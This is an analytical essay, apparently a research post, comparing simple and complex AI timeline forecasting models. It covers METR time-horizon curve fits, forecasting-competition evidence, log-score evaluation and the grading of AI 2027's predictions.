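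Leaving out single points is also an easy test for a trend. Thirteen of the 15 points in the example have neighbours on both sides, so predicting them mostly means filling gaps. Only the last point tests a forecast beyond the end of the remaining data, and that forecast is for half a year ahead, whereas the forecaster wants to look seven years ahead.

### Do the penalties apply to timeline models?

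The statistical reasons to prefer fewer parameters apply to the part of a model that is fitted to data. METR's exponential trend has fitted coefficients, and so does any other curve that a forecaster fits to the same data. But Kwa's eight parameter values and most of the 33 in the AI Futures Model are guesses. Going from eight parameters to 33 is therefore different from going from two fitted coefficients to six. AICc and BIC penalize the number of fitted parameters, so they don't provide a penalty for guessed ones.

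Of the scores above, the marginal likelihood comes closest to being usable, because it can treat guessed ranges as a prior. But it still needs data to compare with the model's output. In METR's note, Kwa wrote that he would ideally test his model on data from before 2026, but he thought this was probably not feasible because the model is mainly about the automation of AI research, and there was very little of that before 2025.

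Kwa said that complex models can be more accurate but are also more prone to overfitting, more sensitive to assumptions and harder to understand. If a model's parameters are guessed rather than fitted to data, the argument against complexity has to be that it involves more guesses, gives the modeler more opportunity to tune them and makes the result harder to check.

### More guesses to get wrong

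A forecaster who multiplies several guesses together also combines their errors. If four guesses are each typically off by a factor of 2, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of 4. With nine guesses, it is typically off by a factor of 8. Independent errors partly cancel, but the errors don't cancel if the forecaster is too optimistic about every guess. Four guesses that are each too high by a factor of 2 make the product 16 times too high.

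This doesn't show that the forecaster should have made fewer guesses. A direct guess at the product might have been off by a factor of 10, and then four independent guesses would have been an improvement. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, regard splitting a problem into parts as a way to simplify it. They say it helps most when forecasters have reliable information about each part, different forces affect the parts, and the parts are easier to predict than the whole. They also warn that errors can multiply when the parts are multiplied together.

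Some parts of timeline models meet these conditions better than others. Growth in computing power has its own data and causes, so it makes sense to forecast it separately. Separating out research taste is much less clearly helpful, because forecasters have little evidence about how fast AI's taste will improve. Even a real mechanism can be a poor addition to a model if nobody can estimate the size of its effect.

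### More room to tune

Having many inputs also makes it easier for a forecaster to arrive at a date they already expected. Suppose a model has ten inputs, and a small, defensible change to each would bring the date forward by three months. Together, the changes would bring it forward by two and a half years. With three such inputs, the date would move by at most nine months. The forecaster need not do this deliberately, as Lifland acknowledged about the AI 2027 inputs.

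Philosophers of science draw a related distinction between predicting evidence and accommodating it. According to *State of the field*, the question is now roughly whether scientists considered the evidence while constructing the theory. If they didn't, the evidence counts as a successful prediction even if it already existed. Those who favour prediction hold that such evidence supports a theory better. On that view, agreement with a recent trend or with other people's forecasts provides little support for a timeline model if its maker considered them while choosing the inputs.

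Small models offer less room for this, but even the revenue extrapolation's date depends heavily on a target that the forecaster chooses.

### Harder checking

The most practical advantage of a smaller model is that it is easier to check. Anyone with a calculator can use Kwa's two equations to reproduce his result to within about a year. The AI 2027 model contained a bug and an assumption of endless returns to research, both of which its developers had missed. A larger model has more places for such mistakes, and fewer readers will look for them.

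Green and Armstrong call a forecasting procedure simple if its users understand it well enough to explain the method, how the model uses prior knowledge, how its parts fit together and how the forecast would help them make a decision. Armstrong once helped interview analysts at a large firm that had paid a vendor a lot for a model of how advertising affected its market share. The vendor ran courses on the model, but none of the analysts could explain how it worked.

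On this definition, the number of variables doesn't matter. Philosophers also use several standards of simplicity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists fewer adjustable parameters, fewer kinds of cause, fewer extraneous assumptions and a more unified explanation. A timeline model can be simple by one standard and not by another. For example, a curve through the time-horizon data needs few parameters, but it doesn't explain why the horizon grows or what would make the growth stop.

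### What a small model leaves out

The main argument against models with few parameters is bias. Suppose a milestone requires a million times the effective compute of January 2026. At the initial growth rate in Kwa's model, 13-fold a year, AI developers would reach it in 5.4 years. If growth slowed to 6-fold a year after the first three years, they would need 6.4 years. A model with one constant growth rate would predict the milestone a year too early, and a better estimate of the current rate wouldn't correct the error.

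The error grows with the distance to the milestone, so a simplification that causes little error in a forecast for 2030 can cause much more in one for 2040. If the requirement were ten billion times the starting level, the constant-growth model's forecast would be 2.6 years too early.

A plain extrapolation leaves out AI's contribution to AI research, which makes the forecast too late, and the slowdown in the growth of computing power, which makes it too early. These two errors partly cancel, so adding just one of the mechanisms could make the forecast worse, even if that mechanism is real and its parameters are right. Something like this happened with the AI 2027 time-horizon model, which included faster research but not the diminishing returns that would have offset part of it. Simplifying a large model carries the same risk, because a modeler who deletes one mechanism may keep the one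 that offset it.

Small models can also be too precise, because fixing a parameter removes its contribution to the forecast's spread. For example, two forecasts might have bell-shaped distributions centred on the start of 2032, with standard deviations of one year and four years. If the milestone arrives exactly then, the narrow forecast will have given that date four times the probability density that the wide one did. If it arrives at the start of 2036, the wide forecast will have given that date about 450 times the density that the narrow one did. The narrow forecast does better only if the milestone arrives within about 1.7 years of the centre.

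Fixing a parameter that adds little to the forecast's spread does almost no harm. A modeler who fixes one that adds a lot should put that uncertainty back when making an all-things-considered forecast.

### Evidence from general forecasting

Researchers have compared simple and complex forecasting methods for decades, mostly in business and economics. Green and Armstrong collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers. In 81 of them, the simple method was more accurate than the complex one or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods had errors that were 27% larger on average.

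| Type of method | Comparisons | Simple method as good or better | Extra error of complex methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 4 | 4 | 28% |
| Extrapolation | 62 | 51 | 28% |
| Models of causes | 23 | 19 | 25% |
| Combinations of forecasts | 8 | 7 | 24% |

One of the studies tested ways of forecasting television audiences on 12 sporting events. A regression with one explanatory variable, fitted to 34 earlier programmes, had errors 37% smaller than those of two more complex regressions. We would expect this from the bias–variance argument when there are so few data points.

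In a study of US presidential elections, replacing the fitted weights in nine established regression models with equal weights reduced the average error by 5%. A model that gave equal weight to all 27 variables from the nine models had an error 48% below that of the typical original model. It used more variables than any of the others but had no separately fitted weights. This suggests that including many relevant factors need not harm a timeline model if the modeler doesn't also try to estimate a precise effect for each from sparse data.

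Green and Armstrong looked especially for studies in which complexity helped, and they asked other researchers for examples. They still called their assessment crude because the studies defined simplicity in different ways, and they didn't claim to have found every study. They had to judge which methods counted as simple, and one research team disagreed with how they treated its results on neural networks. Green and Armstrong also left out some studies that readers suggested, because those studies equated complexity with the number of variables. The review is therefore stronger evidence for methods that people can understand than for methods with few parameters.

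The M competitions, which the forecaster Spyros Makridakis has organized since the early 1980s, are a more controlled test. Competitors submit forecasts before they see the outcomes, and the organizers score everyone on the same data. Green and Armstrong calculated that errors from simple methods were 34% smaller than those from complex methods in the first competition, 27% smaller in the second and only about 1% smaller in the third. They thought the gap had closed because competitors had learned which simple methods were hard to beat and had stopped entering some of the complex ones that failed.

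The fourth competition produced a more mixed result. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M4 Competition*, compared 61 methods on 100,000 time series. Slawek Smyl won with a method that combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a standard technique that gives recent data more weight. INSEAD Knowledge's *Decision Makers Should Rely on Hybrid Forecasting Models*, which Makridakis and Smyl wrote, reports that this method was nearly 10% more accurate than the competition's benchmark, a combination of three simple methods. All six entries based purely on machine learning did worse than the benchmark, according to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020).

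Smyl's method and the runner-up also got their 95% prediction intervals about right, whereas most forecasting methods make them too narrow. The complex methods here were better at both predicting values and expressing uncertainty. But a later analysis found that the median of four ordinary statistical methods was about as accurate as either of them.

Complex methods clearly won the fifth competition, described in *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020). Competitors received more than five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores and forecast the next 28 days. Including totals for departments, stores and states, they had 42,840 series to predict. The winner trained 220 machine-learning models and averaged the forecasts of six of them for each product in each store. The winner's error was 22.4% lower than that of the best simple benchmark,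 a form of exponential smoothing.

Most of the other competitors did not benefit from complexity. Of the 5,507 teams, only 415, or 7.5%, beat the benchmark, and fewer than half beat a naive forecast. Another 257 teams had submitted a forecast that would have beaten the benchmark but selected a different one for final scoring, probably because they relied on misleading results from their own tests. The best complex method was much better than the best simple one, but choosing a complex method did not guarantee an advantage.

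The size of the advantage also varied. Among the top 50 teams, the average improvement over the benchmark was 40% for Walmart's total sales in the data and about 3% for individual products, whose sales are more erratic. Adding information about promotions and special events to one version of exponential smoothing also made it about 6% more accurate.

### Do these results carry over to a one-off event?

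M5 competitors had nearly 60 million daily sales figures to learn from. With that much data, a model can have many parameters without much variance, and the teams could test each addition on past months. Timeline forecasters have at most a few dozen measurements for many of their inputs and none for others. Their situation is closer to the television study, which covered 34 programmes and found that the model with one variable forecast best.

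AI timeline forecasts also reach much further relative to their data. M5 competitors forecast 28 days, about 1.5% of the period they could study. The same proportion of the six years of time-horizon data from 2019 to 2025 is about one month. A method that continues a stable pattern well for a month may do badly over seven years, as computing power, staff and research methods change. Simple extrapolations have this problem at least as much as complex models, so the competitions are weak evidence that a simple trend will hold until an Automated Coder arrives.

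The studies also tested little that resembles a timeline model. Only four of Green and Armstrong's 97 comparisons concern judgment, on topics such as surveys of buying intentions and ways of predicting how conflicts end. None compares a simulation built from eight guesses with one built from 33. Green and Armstrong do argue that simple methods can cope with unusual events, and they cite a study that forecast how many people would take up two new government programmes. In that study, asking experts to propose and discuss similar cases reduced the error by up to 54% compared with unaided judgment. But government programmes have many precedents, and forecasters disagree about whether the automation of AI research has any.

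The lesson that carries over best to timeline models is Green and Armstrong's recommendation to start with a simple method and add complexity only when it is needed. That means adding a mechanism when there is good reason to think that leaving it out would move the forecast date by more than the uncertainty about the size of its effect. Slower growth in computing power probably meets this test for any forecast that runs far into the 2030s, but some finer distinctions between research skills may not.

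It is also hard to tell from a one-off event which model was better. Luck mostly averages out across 42,840 series, but a poor model can come close to a single date by accident. Forecasters will learn more from the quantities their models predict along the way, such as time horizons, uplift and revenue, which they can compare with new measurements several times a year.

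## Can the data on AI progress choose between simple and complex curves?

Forecasters fit curves to METR's time horizons more often than to any other measure of AI progress, and METR publishes the underlying data. In 2026 several researchers refitted these data with other curves, some simpler than METR's and some more complex.

METR's own analysis first fits a success curve to each AI system's results to get a time horizon, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates. A modeler can add parameters to either step, but the success curves draw on thousands of task attempts, while the straight line has only one point per AI system.

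### Four trends that fit about equally well

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, combined the two steps in one Bayesian model. It comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of unequal difficulty. The basic equation is

P(success) = σ(a × (ability − difficulty)),

where σ is the logistic function and a measures how sharply a task separates strong AI systems from weak ones. METR treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Moss let difficulty depend on the logarithm of the human time plus a random amount, which turned out to be large. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is about as hard as a typical task nearly five times as long.

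Moss then tried four trends for how ability depends on release date. The linear trend in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon, with a doubling time of about 4.3 months. The quadratic trend is superexponential, the power law can be faster or slower than exponential, and the saturating trend is an S-curve with a ceiling. The table gives the mean date at which each trend reaches each of two time horizons, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

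| Trend | Parameters | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

The trends' ELPD-LOO scores, which measure how well a model predicts left-out data, differed by at most about 6 points. That is a very small difference for data covering 228 tasks and more than a dozen AI systems, or roughly 3,000 combinations. If each combination counts as one data point, the best trend assigned the average result only about 0.2% more probability than the worst did.

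The choice of trend greatly affects the forecast, though. Adding one parameter to make the linear trend quadratic moves the predicted date of a 125-year horizon, Lifland's requirement for an Automated Coder, two years and seven months earlier and widens the interval by more than half. Growing from one month to 125 years takes between ten and eleven doublings, or nearly four years on the linear trend and about two on the quadratic.

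The parameter counts in the table cover only the trend. The full model also estimates a difficulty for every task and an ability for every AI system, so it has hundreds of parameters whichever trend it uses.

ELPD-LOO is also a weak test of a trend if it leaves out one result at a time. If the missing result is GPT-5's on a single task, its results on the other tasks already show how capable it is, so the prediction hardly depends on whether ability has grown along a line or a curve. A harder test would be to leave out all the results for the newest systems and predict them, because the model could then rely only on the trend.

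Moss also fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date, as AI 2027's superexponential curve does. The data hardly moved the estimate of that date from its prior distribution. The date therefore adds close to zero effective parameters, and anyone who uses such a curve has to choose the date by judgment.

The power law's fitted exponent implies superexponential growth, so among power-law curves the data don't support growth slower than exponential. But the saturating trend, in which growth slows, fits about as well.

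Kwa pointed out that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that Moss had used only the results from METR's newer set of tasks. Kwa guessed that a straight line and a power law bending slightly upward would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted the four trends to the combined data, which added about four years of history. The trends became harder to tell apart, with the largest gap in ELPD-LOO falling to about 3 points. With the older systems included, the data have a kink that no single smooth trend fits well.

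Moss considered a line with a kink but skipped it because the fitting takes so long. Such a line has four parameters: a level, a slope before the kink, a slope after it, and the date of the kink. A reader later fitted one, and the fit put the kink in early 2024 and made the later slope nearly eight times as steep.

The reader then compared the trends by stacking, which looks for the mixture of models that best predicts left-out data. The kinked line got 64% of the weight, which is not the probability that it is right. The reader interpreted this result as only slightly favoring the kinked line, since the kinked and straight lines fit almost equally well.

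### A sigmoid with a ceiling

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, drew a much bolder conclusion from a curve with only one more parameter than METR's. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading AI systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted the sigmoid

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. A sigmoid rises fastest at its inflection point, where it is halfway to the ceiling. The fit put this point at 6 June 2025, so by this curve the horizon was already gaining fewer minutes each month.

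They also built a larger model with two technologies. One is the base language model, and the other is the training in step-by-step reasoning that began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d)).

Here b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for systems without reasoning training. The candidate curves for b and r were sigmoids, exponentials and splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomials). With sigmoids, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. In this model, each technology levels off, and overall growth continues only if another one takes over in time.

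Their table of errors compares the curves. The parameter counts below include every constant in the equations for h.

| Curve | Parameters | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One sigmoid | 3 | 27 |
| Two sigmoids | 6 | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 2 | 340 |
| Two splines | 14 | 512 |
| Two exponentials | 6 | 2,875 |

The single sigmoid appears to beat METR's exponential by a factor of 12. Ge and colleagues admitted that comparing their larger model with METR's curve is "not rigorous", because their model has more parameters. They also said that the different loss functions make such comparisons unfair. The loss function, which is the measure of error that a fit minimises, matters more in this table than the number of parameters.

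METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts the same for every AI system. Ge and colleagues fitted their single sigmoid by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, and the table uses the same measure.

Suppose a curve predicts a time horizon 20% below METR's 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and twice the measured 5.4 minutes for the original GPT-4. The errors are about 35 minutes and 5 minutes, so the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max error counts about 40 times as much as the GPT-4 error once both are squared. If the errors are measured on a logarithmic scale before squaring, the GPT-4 error counts about ten times as much as the other.

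A sigmoid fitted to time horizons in minutes can miss the early systems by a large factor and add almost nothing to its total error, because those systems' horizons are so short. The fitted sigmoid reaches half its ceiling in June 2025. METR's horizons were 94 minutes for o3 that April and 109 minutes for Grok 4 that July, so the ceiling must be about 200 minutes. A sigmoid with this ceiling that also follows METR's other figures for 2025 gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than half a minute, which is more than three doublings too low but an error of only five minutes.

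A logarithmic scale shows another problem with the sigmoid. Its doubling time can only get longer, but METR (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days for the whole period since 2019.

The larger models in the table have errors too high for all the fits to have minimised the same quantity. The model with two exponentials becomes a single exponential, METR's curve, as γ₂ approaches zero, so its lowest possible error is no higher than that curve's. Yet its error in the table is more than eight times as large. The model with two sigmoids likewise contains the single sigmoid and has over seven times its error.

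Ge and colleagues fitted the larger models to successes and failures on individual tasks, but scored them on errors in minutes. The comparison between two sigmoids and two exponentials is fairer, since both models have six parameters and were fitted by the same procedure. The sigmoids have a far lower error, but this error is also measured in minutes on the data used for fitting, so it mostly reflects how closely each curve fits the last few systems.

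### What later measurements refute

In January 2026, before Ge and colleagues posted their paper, METR had estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the paper's 15 systems. That estimate is above the 200-minute ceiling (3 hours 20 minutes), but its 95% interval began at 1 hour 49 minutes, so this measurement alone didn't rule out the ceiling.

Later models exceeded the ceiling. In March, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at just under 12 hours, about three and a half times the ceiling. In May, it estimated that of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, nearly five times the ceiling. METR had changed its set of tasks, but that raised the horizon of Opus 4.5 by only 11% and that of GPT-5 by 55%. METR also re-estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 using only unpublished tasks and correcting for errors in the human times. The lowest of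 these estimates was over five hours, still above the ceiling.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* put the paper at the top of a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". The post argues that every exponential eventually levels off, but not necessarily at the time someone analyses it. For someone who knows nothing about a trend's causes, it recommends Lindy's law, by which a trend that has lasted seven years has an even chance of lasting seven more and a 22% chance of ending within two (1 − 7/(7 + 2)).

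This rule uses a single number, the age of the trend, and like Davidson's priors it depends on the chosen start date. It also can't be used to choose between exponential and superexponential growth.

The new measurements refute one particular sigmoid, but they don't show that the horizon has no ceiling. A sigmoid that has reached a given percentage of its ceiling is that same percentage below its initial exponential. A ceiling of 160 hours, for example, would lower a 16-hour horizon by only 10%. METR's intervals usually extend by a factor of about two in each direction, so a single measurement could reveal a ceiling only once the curve was about halfway to it, though several measurements together could reveal it somewhat earlier.

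The two-sigmoid model is harder to refute. As fitted, it agreed with METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. A horizon of 12 hours in early 2026 was well above METR's seven-month trend, so it counts against the fitted values. But Ge and colleagues proved that a product of any number of sigmoids can keep growing until the last one levels off, so a defender of the model can add a third technology to explain faster growth. The number of technologies still to come is a free parameter that past data can't determine.

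Ge and colleagues said from the start that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they weren't offering a rigorous forecast. When their paper later appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, its title had changed from a question to a statement, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In the abstract, they still claim that the inflection point has passed, and they now also call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

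### Testing curves on later AI systems

A better test of a growth curve is to fit it to the AI systems released before some date and predict later ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity. For METR's horizons, it first fitted each curve to the systems released up to January 2024 and predicted later ones, then repeated the process, adding one system to the fitting data each time. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months.

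Two straight lines performed best, one for systems with reasoning training and one for those without. On the logarithmic scale, the two lines have four parameters in total, compared with two for a single exponential. Reasoning systems started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The two-line model also did best on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities and on a set of mathematics benchmarks. On a fourth measure, which allows AI systems only five attempts to submit working code, a single straight line did best.

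This is evidence that two extra parameters can be justified even with few data points, but it is weaker than it looks because the choice to split the data benefited from hindsight. The predictions were out-of-sample, but no reasoning systems had come out by January 2024, so nobody forecasting then would have known to split the data this way.

Several other curves that grow faster than exponentially also fit the horizon data well, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. Six months is also a short test for a curve that forecasters want to extend by several years. Splitting the trend into two straight lines describes the speed-up of 2024 but doesn't show whether growth will speed up again.

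### Where to put an extra parameter

The data are much more useful for choosing how to model success on tasks. METR's standard method gives each AI system its own horizon and slope, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. After METR found a mistake in the method, Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, examined the method in the March note.

The fitting procedure had included a penalty that pulled every slope towards zero. This made the curves too shallow, so those for recent systems crossed 50% at longer tasks. Removing the penalty lowered these 50% horizons by up to 20%.

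Barry then tried pulling the slopes towards their average instead. The harder he pulled, the better the curves predicted left-out tasks, and in the limit all the AI systems had the same slope. He compared this shared-slope version with about a dozen others by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time for each system and predicting the results. The shared slope did best on both of his measures of error.

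Separate slopes do worse because a few odd failures can distort them. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks. If a system fails some of them, the whole fitted curve becomes shallower, which can push the 50% point towards longer tasks. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved.

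A shared slope averages such accidents over all the systems and gives an estimate of a little over 8 hours for Opus 4.6. The difference from 12 hours is about half a doubling, or two months of progress at the recent rate, so it affects the description of Opus 4.6 more than the predicted arrival of an Automated Coder.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, extended this work with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted results on each group from results on the other four. They used four scores, two for the success probabilities in general and two for the 50% and 80% horizons. They calculated each score with three different task weightings, which gave 12 metrics.

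The shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of the 12 metrics. Replacing the straight-line relationship between log human time and difficulty with a spline, the same one for every AI system, then improved all 12. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each system, but these didn't beat the shared slope.

| Success curve | Approximate parameters for 26 systems | Result on left-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
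| Separate slopes | 52 | Worse than a shared slope on 11 of 12 metrics |
| Shared slope | 27 | Baseline |
| Shared slope and shared spline | 31 | Better than the baseline on all 12 |
| Separate splines | More than 100 | No better than the baseline in METR's test |

Removing 25 parameters helped, and so did adding about four, so the number of parameters alone would not have predicted both results. Only a system's own results can determine its slope, whereas the results of all 26 systems help determine a shared spline. In January, Kwa had explained in METR's note on the limitations of time horizons that there weren't enough tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. That is a good reason not to give every system its own spline, but it doesn't apply to a shared one.

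The improvements are modest. For most individual systems, the intervals are too wide to show that the new model is better, and the evidence comes from pooling the systems. Much of the gain comes from six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

The data also contain less information than the same number of independent attempts would. If repeated attempts by the same system at the same task were independent, about 60% of these sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure is 83%. Nguyen and Fithian therefore fitted another model that allows for correlation between repeated attempts, and it also beat the baseline on all 12 metrics.

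A disagreement between Moss and Barry shows how much the placement of a parameter can matter. Moss estimated that one of the best systems of late 2025 had an 80% horizon of only about 5 minutes, counting hard and easy tasks of each length. METR's figure was 42 minutes, and Barry's own Bayesian model gave recent systems about twice METR's figures. Barry suspected that Moss's estimate differed because his model used a single parameter for all unexplained differences in difficulty. METR had estimated the human times for some tasks rather than measuring them, and errors in those estimates can look like differences in difficulty. Barry's model treated tasks with measured and estimated times separately.

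This large disagreement about the present level has a limited effect on Moss's forecasts. Counting the full spread of difficulty, instead of only tasks of average difficulty, delays the date forecast for an 80% horizon of 125 years by 10 to 20 months, depending on the trend. Switching from the quadratic trend to the linear one delays it by almost three years or more.

### Why better success curves don't settle the growth curve

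Nguyen and Fithian used release dates only to plot their results, not to fit their models. They wrote that they don't challenge the exponential growth in METR's plot. A model can predict success on left-out tasks very well without predicting how capable the next AI system will be.

Their spline does affect how to interpret a growth curve. It is nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, which means these tasks are all about equally hard for AI. A small gain in ability can therefore move a system through most of this range, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot.

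The same could happen with longer tasks. If year-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than month-long tasks, steady gains in ability will produce superexponential growth in the horizon. Lifland's view that very long tasks differ little in difficulty implies that the spline flattens out. If it becomes steeper instead, horizon growth will slow even if ability keeps improving at the same rate. The AI Futures Model's doubling difficulty growth factor therefore depends partly on the shape of this spline at task lengths for which nobody has data.

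METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Moss's linear and quadratic trends reach a one-month horizon ten months apart, and their intervals still overlap there. To distinguish the trends using horizon measurements alone, researchers would need to test AI systems on tasks several times longer than any in METR's set.

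## Have simple or complex timeline models forecast better?

The fairest way to compare timeline models of different sizes is to test each one's forecasts against data that didn't exist when its makers finished it. Unlike AIC, this out-of-sample score needs no penalty for extra parameters, because overfitting already lowers it. The test also works when parameters are guessed, so it can compare a two-parameter trend with a 33-parameter simulation.

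### How to score a forecast

Timeline models produce probabilities, so the score has to take account of how confident a forecast was. The logarithmic score does this:

score = ln p(outcome),

where p(outcome) is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. A forecast that gave the outcome a 50% chance scores −0.69, and one that gave it 1% scores −4.6. The best possible score for a yes-or-no event is 0. For a date or a time horizon, p is a probability density.

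Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an average score of −0.61 by reporting 70% and −0.76 by reporting 90%.

Nobody can yet score a model on its date for the Automated Coder, because none has arrived. But each year without a milestone provides a little evidence. Epoch AI's Direct Approach gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, so its log score for that part of its forecast is ln 0.9, or −0.11. A rival that gave 1% would score −0.01, so the outcome would favor it by a factor of only 1.1.

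We can learn more from quantities that change along the way, such as benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes an AI Digest survey that asked people to predict such quantities over a year. Respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

A modeler can also backtest a model by running it on old data. In METR's note, Kwa doubted that this was feasible for his model, and his own numbers support that doubt. If AI could do at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025, uplift was at most 1.25. With labour's exponent at 0.21, the middle of its range, that uplift increases research output by only 5%. A version of the model without automation would have predicted nearly the same progress up to 2025, so a modeler couldn't use a backtest to judge the automation equation.

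### One year of METR's trend

METR's exponential trend is the simplest model with a record to check. The second and current edition of METR's measurements uses the original method with a larger set of tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In that edition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 346 days later, has one of just under 12 hours.

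The forecast for Opus 4.6 depends entirely on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Systems used to estimate it | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | All since 2019 | 3.1 hours |
| 165 days | Since 2023, first edition | 4.3 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023, current edition | 6.2 hours |
| 4 months | 2024 and 2025, first edition | 7.2 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024, current edition | 14.8 hours |

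Only the seven-month and four-month rows are fair tests, because forecasters were already using rates like these in spring 2025. AI 2027, for example, used 4.5 months for its first doubling. The other three rates are based partly on systems that came out later in 2025.

Suppose each forecast is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one doubling. The measured value, twelve hours, is 2.0 doublings above the seven-month forecast and 0.7 above the four-month one. The four-month forecast therefore scores 1.6 points higher, because it gave the measured value about five times the probability density that the seven-month forecast did.

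Both forecasts come from the same two-parameter curve, but changing which years it was fitted to more than doubled the predicted horizon. The three-parameter sigmoid had a ceiling of about 3.3 hours, so it failed in much the same way as the seven-month trend. In this test, the fitting window mattered more than the number of parameters.

The comparison is limited because it uses only one system, Opus 4.6, which set a record when METR measured it, whereas a trend line describes typical leading systems. Opus 4.6's measured horizon also depends on how the success curve is fitted. The shared-slope method gives a little over 8 hours, which would cut the four-month forecast's advantage from a factor of five to about 2.5.

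The change of edition also affects the forecast in the table. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of recent systems. This steepened the trend since 2023, which alone raises the forecast from 4.3 to 6.2 hours.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 made many more predictions than METR's trend, and its makers have graded them twice. Their method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, estimate the pace of real events relative to the scenario, and adjust the forecast to match. If the scenario puts an event six months after its start and the event takes a year, the pace is 0.5.

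In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that overall progress on the quantitative predictions was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted, though individual results varied widely.

| Quantity | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
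| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| Growth in computing power | Fast growth | Mostly on pace, though the largest training run may not have grown |

The 65% depends on how the graders combined the results. They averaged within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power. The graders thought compute deserved less weight because most of their uncertainty was about how much AI capability a given amount of compute would produce. This reason is sensible, but it means the grade depends partly on the graders' judgment.

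In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast. At that pace an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The second grading dropped the late-2025 compute predictions and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the badly missed one for SWE-bench. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from a change in what the forecasters counted.

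Both gradings compare events with a single storyline. They don't score the probabilities from the timelines model behind it, so nobody can turn the 65% or the 75% into a logarithmic score.

The time-horizon prediction comes closer to testing the model itself. The AI Futures Project estimated that METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The ratio was only 0.66 when compared with the curve on a graph the forecasters had shared, because they had drawn that curve incorrectly.

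The mistake affected how outsiders judged the model. After METR measured an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5 in 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called the result strong evidence against AI 2027's superexponential growth. The line tdko used for comparison reached four hours at the end of 2025. If that line came from the faulty graph, as seems likely, the result was evidence against the graph more than against the model.

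When plotted correctly, AI 2027's superexponential formula gives almost the same forecast for the end of 2025 as an ordinary exponential with the same first doubling time. Starting from a time horizon of 15 minutes in spring 2025, the superexponential reaches 54 minutes and the exponential reaches 51. METR's figure for one of the best systems of late 2025 was 42 minutes, which is close to both. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the extra parameter improved the forecast.

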